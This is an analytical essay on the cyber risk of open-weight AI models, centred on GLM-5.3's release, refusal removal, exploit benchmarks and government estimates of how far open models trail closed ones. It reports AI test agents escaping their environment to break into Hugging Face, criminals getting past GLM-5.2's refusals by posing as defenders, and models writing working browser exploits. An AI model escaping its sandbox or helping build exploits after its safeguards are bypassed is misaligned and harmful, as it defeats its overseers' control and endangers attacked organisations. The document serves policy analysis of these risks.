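No serious attack using GLM-5.3 has been publicly documented. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of none by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). Irregular's results, published at the end of October, came from simulations. Axios reported in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, but those attacks happened before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

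Lambert argues that the lack of attacks weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster. The model had 94,000 downloads in about a week, so many people could have misused it, and a large wave of attacks would probably have been noticed.

It is weaker evidence that attackers aren't using GLM-5.3 at all. Z.ai has no record of what people do with a copy on rented hardware, and the victim of an exploit usually can't tell which model helped write it. Attackers who found a valuable new flaw would also have good reason to exploit it quietly.

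### Small defenders and large competitors

Z.ai argues that strong security tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to organisations that a few American companies have approved. It wrote that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and needs "an open shield". Through its Open Source Shield programme, it offered to audit selected projects and give defenders access to its models. Wagner compared this to a version of Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics".

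The best example in Z.ai's favour involves its previous model, GLM-5.2. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Leading American models couldn't help Hugging Face investigate because of their safeguards. That is a serious problem for a company that has been attacked, and Hugging Face solved it by using GLM-5.2, an open model.

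However, GLM-5.2 was good enough for that job, even though it had failed all 100 of Anthropic's tasks that required taking control of a program. The example shows that defenders benefit from an open model that will discuss attacks, but not that they need one as good as GLM-5.3 at building them.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned on 17 August that open-weight models with the strongest cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. Fasano and colleagues agreed that GLM-5.3 gives criminals significantly more capability, but said it also helps defenders. They asked governments to test its successors.

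OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly with Z.ai. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.3 scored 60 at $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. New rules for open models would help both American companies commercially. But Z.ai also has a business to promote, and its share price rose more than 2,000 percent between January and late June. Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own computer, warns against taking Anthropic's report as proof that closed models are better. He also concedes that the freedom he values lets people remove GLM-5.3's safeguards.

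Supporters of open weights had some reassuring evidence before August. American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, and found that it never ran code of its own choosing on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. With their safeguards off, the best closed models did so on an average of 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this result as a sign that the alarm may be exaggerated. That conclusion was reasonable for Kimi K3, but the result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which wrote 50 complete exploits in Anthropic's tests.

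Lawfare, an American publication on national security, took a different view in July, arguing that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, because keeping such models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". This is good advice about where to direct effort, but it doesn't justify publishing such models sooner, because governments and companies need time to strengthen their systems.

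### What a delay can do before open weights

A delay gives defenders less time with an open-weight model than with a closed one. Anyone can download the finished open-weight model on release day, so nobody has to spend time making a copy. A two-week delay therefore gives defenders only two weeks.

A developer can still learn from limited use during the delay, which is why Casper and colleagues recommend partial access before an open release. The most important change it can then make is to cancel the release. Z.ai made cancelling harder by announcing a date at launch, since customers and competitors would have noticed if the weights had not appeared.

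Casper and colleagues also want developers to try removing a model's safeguards before release, so that they test it in the form attackers will use. Z.ai had time to do this. Anthropic's version took about 2,200 hours on one graphics chip, so a cluster of 64 chips could do it in a day and a half. Z.ai would then have known before publication that the model's refusals would not last.

Making refusals harder to remove would help, but Casper and colleagues think that enough additional training can undo any safeguard. A developer can at best make removal slow and expensive, which may not be enough because only one person has to do it. If removal had cost $100,000 instead of $1,200, most criminals could not have paid for it, but they could still have downloaded the modified model from someone who had.

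A more lasting approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns the skills it would teach. Researchers have had some success with this in biology, but it may not work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A developer that discovers a dangerous skill two weeks before release would also have to retrain the model to use this approach. Z.ai might have been able to train a second version without the security tasks and publish only that one, but that version might still have had some of GLM-5.3's skill at exploits, which may have come partly from general programming practice.

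Z.ai could also have held back the weights for the 90 days that vendors usually get to fix a flaw, which would have moved their release to 12 November. Companies that repair their own products could have fixed many of the 2,383 embargoed flaws by then, though volunteer maintainers would probably have needed much longer. Meanwhile, Z.ai could have kept selling access to GLM-5.3 through its own service, as it had since the first day.

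## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on about 28 August 2026, 143 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. That interval compares only two models, which were not quite equally capable. Several institutes have measured the capability lag more systematically by comparing many models on the same tests. Their figures for models released in 2026 range from two to eight months, partly because they test different skills and count from different dates.

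### Measuring the lag

To measure how far an open-weight model trails closed ones, a tester gives them the same tasks and finds the earliest closed model that scored as well as the open one. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates. An open model released in June that matches a closed model from February is four months behind.

Testers rarely have results for every model on every task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, therefore estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so it can place models on one scale even if they attempted different tasks. A model with a 400-point lead on this scale has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91% of the time.

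The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows this with a general index of AI ability. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops.

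The lag at release is more useful to defenders because it measures how long a capability existed before anyone could download a model that had it. But it can underestimate that time. As Raschka notes, a company may have reached the same score earlier with a model it kept private.

### The British study of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023 and published its first comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

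AISI first gave the models 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill such as exploiting a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 require a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight would normally require someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

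AISI also had the models attack simulated networks, where they had to plan and carry out a long series of steps. One simulation, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, where GLM-5.2 got stuck.

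AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The four-month figure is the more reliable of the two because AISI had far more narrow tasks than simulated networks. AISI also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. If planning was the problem, better software around the model might get it further. AISI did little to bring out the open models' best performance and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly, which would make the true lag a little shorter.

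AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 nearly did so the next month, at least in building exploits.

### What CAISI found

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found it about four months behind in cybersecurity, level with Claude Opus 4.6. But across all subjects, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had rated the model's programming between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6.

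| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 57.2% |

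Nearly every strong model now gets most of the questions right on the tests in the first two rows, so those tests can no longer separate strong models, and GLM-5.2's similar scores don't show that it has caught up. The gap is wider on the private programming test than on the public one, perhaps because a public test's problems can end up in a model's training data.

Old tests also make comparisons over long periods less reliable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to judge all past models by a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits a particular era. A test that was hard in 2024 may show the gap closing in 2026 only because both open and closed models now get top scores on it.

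How far Kimi K3 trails closed models can depend heavily on the skill measured. On Raschka's general index, it was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. But it had written no complete exploits in the joint British and American test in July, in which the best closed models averaged 20. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which until then only four publicly released closed models had done.

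The average of 20 hides large differences between closed models. The Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* describes results in which Mythos Preview gained full code execution on 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on only one, although both models date from April. Kimi K3 would have looked almost level on this measure if compared only with GPT-5.5. The lag is always measured against the best closed model, so for a few months it may reflect a single company's lead.

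GLM-5.3 did much better than Kimi K3 at building exploits. In September, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed closed models by about four months. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploit code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's estimate of how far GLM-5.3 trails closed models is close to CAISI's when counted from the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August. On Epoch's index of cybersecurity skill, GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162), and Mythos Preview scores 165. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, which looks longer than CAISI's estimate, but they counted back from October. They also caution that some of the scores rest on only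 a few tests. When GLM-5.3's weights came out, GPT-5.4 was five to six months old, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were four to five months old.

Some estimates also differ because the lag varies by task. CAISI found DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI found it five months behind on narrow hacking tasks.

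| Open-weight model | Skill | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months | CAISI |
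| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months, as of October | Mantell and Stewart |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days at release | Raschka |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures suggest that it is shrinking in cybersecurity, though the 2026 estimate rests on two models. The lag in general ability shows no clear trend. In late 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, and it later put the average since January 2026 at four months. Raschka's figures also vary widely from model to model. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026, almost three times the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro a month earlier.

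### 143 days, and what the delay is worth

GLM-5.3 came 143 days after Mythos Preview, a gap of just under five months, which is within AISI's range. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public 63 days into that gap, 80 days before GLM-5.3.

The figure slightly understates how long open models took to match Mythos Preview, since GLM-5.3 was still a little weaker in Anthropic's tests. But Z.ai's subscribers could use GLM-5.3 before its weights were released, starting on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic's announcement.

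A lag in months also corresponds to a difference in ability. If the best models' ability doubles every *D* months, a model *L* months behind is weaker by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). Suppose hacking ability, measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete, doubles every 4.7 months. A four-month lag then means a factor of about 1.8, and a seven-month lag means a factor of about 2.8. If ability doubles every nine months instead, the factors are about 1.4 and 1.7.

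In a study of offensive hacking tasks, the best models tested in early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts 3.2 hours, according to a summary by Jack Clark reposted on the site 4o4-ai. With that task length doubling every 4.7 months, an open model four to seven months behind would succeed half the time on tasks of 1.1 to 1.8 hours. The study put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind.

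Whether that difference protects anyone depends on the attack. If breaking into a badly defended company takes an expert one hour, both models can probably do it, so the closed model's lead doesn't protect the company. The lead matters for attacks that would take an expert two or three hours, but only until open models catch up.

### From test scores to real attacks

The simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-run company's. Nobody defends them, setting off an alarm has no consequences for the attacker, and the designers built in a route to the goal. Kimi K3's one complete run therefore suggests that the model can attack small, weakly defended organisations, as UK AISI and CAISI conclude, but is little evidence of how it would fare against a bank.

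In a test closer to a real attack, Epoch AI studied the patch gap, the period when the code for a security fix is public but the update has not reached users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, without human help, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The exploits were web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker.

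Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the experiment ran offline and that the same approach failed against Chrome. The experiment is still better evidence than a benchmark score, because the model attacked recent versions of a browser with more than 200 million users. It also suggests that attackers can use an open model's skills as soon as they have the model, without first finding a previously unknown flaw.

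There is less evidence about actual criminals. Soon after GLM-5.2 came out in June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. One method was to claim to be protecting a company. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that many of the AI-generated exploits researchers had found in use were not very good, and that most criminals did not yet have the skill to use AI on a large scale.

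The mood changed in October after a run of critical flaws, including PHP2Shell, that people called "Black October". Nathan Lambert, who had doubted the case for restricting open models earlier that month, returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). But the number of flaws disclosed does not show that open models caused the trouble, because defenders with the strongest closed models were also finding flaws at a record rate. Every fix they published also gave attackers something to study.

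Tests of a model alone can also underestimate an attacker. Booz Allen, an American consultancy that sells security services, argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that the real risk comes from the whole system, including the tools and software that directs the model. An attacker who builds that software well could get more out of an older model than a tester does.

### Price and hardware

Open models were much cheaper to use in AISI's tests. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

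A lower price can make up for some lack of skill by allowing more attempts. For the cost of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 45 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 90 percent. Repeated attempts help most when failures have no consequences, as when someone searches a program for flaws on their own machine. On a live network, 44 failed attempts would probably alert the defenders. More attempts also do not help if the model cannot do the task at all.

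Hardware is no great obstacle either, since attackers can rent data-centre chips in the cloud, as CAISI did to test GLM-5.2.

### Safeguards change the comparison

AISI and CAISI try to prevent refusals during testing so they can measure what models can do. CAISI tested the American models' hacking skills with the companies' filters switched off. Ordinary customers face those filters, so they may get less help from the newest closed model than its score suggests.

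GLM-5.2 refused most questions with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI gave it. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 also refused none of the tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's narrow tasks, so AISI asked again until it complied.

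Closed models often refuse to help a criminal with an ordinary account, so an open model that complies may be the best attacking tool that person can get, even if it is seven months behind. The release of its weights effectively gives that person their first access to a strong model for attacks.

Skilled attackers may not need to wait for an open model. Booz Allen notes that in autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large-scale espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI, in which the spies used Claude, a closed model. The capability lag overstates how much time defenders have against such attackers, because misuse can start the day a closed model goes on sale.

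An open release still makes a difference even when a closed model with the same capability is already on sale. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios that someone running an open model on their own hardware operates with "zero visibility to any provider or defender".

### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown offer an economic explanation for the lag. Over time, chips provide more computing power per dollar, and better training methods need less computing power. Training a model to any fixed level of ability therefore keeps getting cheaper, and more developers can afford it. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect.

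The same improvements let the richest developers get a better model for the money they were already spending. This is the performance effect, and it explains why the leaders can stay ahead while their old capabilities spread. A dangerous capability will therefore usually appear first at one of a few large companies, which will then have a chance to discover it, warn others and help build defences before smaller developers catch up.

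Simple arithmetic shows how the two effects produce a lag. Suppose a leader can spend ten times as much as a follower, both budgets stay the same, and the cost of a given level of ability falls by three quarters every year. The follower can then afford to match the leader's current model in about 20 months. If the leader could spend only twice as much, the follower would need six months.

On these assumptions, a lag of four to seven months corresponds to the leading American companies spending only 1.6 to 2.2 times as much as the open-weight developers. If the actual ratio is higher, falling costs alone cannot explain why the lag is so short. Distillation, published research, growing budgets at the open-weight developers, or a greater focus on the skills that benchmarks measure could also help explain it.

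The leaders' advantage protects other people only if a better model can counter a worse one. In software it often can, because defenders can use the stronger model to look for flaws that attackers with the weaker one would find later. In biology the stronger model may not help much once somebody has released a virus. The access effect is what matters then, because the harm depends on what the weaker model can do, however far ahead the leader is.

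### Using the buffer

Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why Helen Toner's "adaptation buffer" exists. Toner would rather society used the buffer to build defences than to try to stop AI capabilities from spreading, which would mean controlling more and more people with increasingly ordinary computers.

AISI's study can be read as estimating the buffer for hacking. AISI likewise describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and concludes that they have only "a short window". But the buffer and the lag may differ in length. Defenders can start preparing earlier if a company warns them while a model is still in training, or if the trend is clear enough to forecast. The buffer may also end gradually, because some attackers will take months to learn to use a new open model well.

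A steady lag helps only with defences that can be completed before open-weight models catch up. That is enough time for many software updates, but not for replacing a power grid's control systems. Even with software, volunteer maintainers already have years of reported flaws to work through.

If a defence takes 24 months to build and open models trail closed ones by five months, defenders who start when a closed model first shows the dangerous capability will finish 19 months after attackers get an open model that has it. To finish in time, they would have to start 19 months before any closed model had the capability. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, the best model at that point would be about one-sixteenth as capable. It would be hard to persuade a government or a company to spend a lot of money based on what such a model could do.

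The objection is weaker where the same measure works against many kinds of attack. AISI repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI. A company that keeps offline backups and limits what each account can access is better protected against both today's human hackers and next year's models, so it does not need a precise forecast. Some of the measures Toner suggests for biology share this advantage. Hospitals can stockpile protective equipment without knowing which virus to expect, whereas vaccine development usually has to wait until someone identifies the virus.
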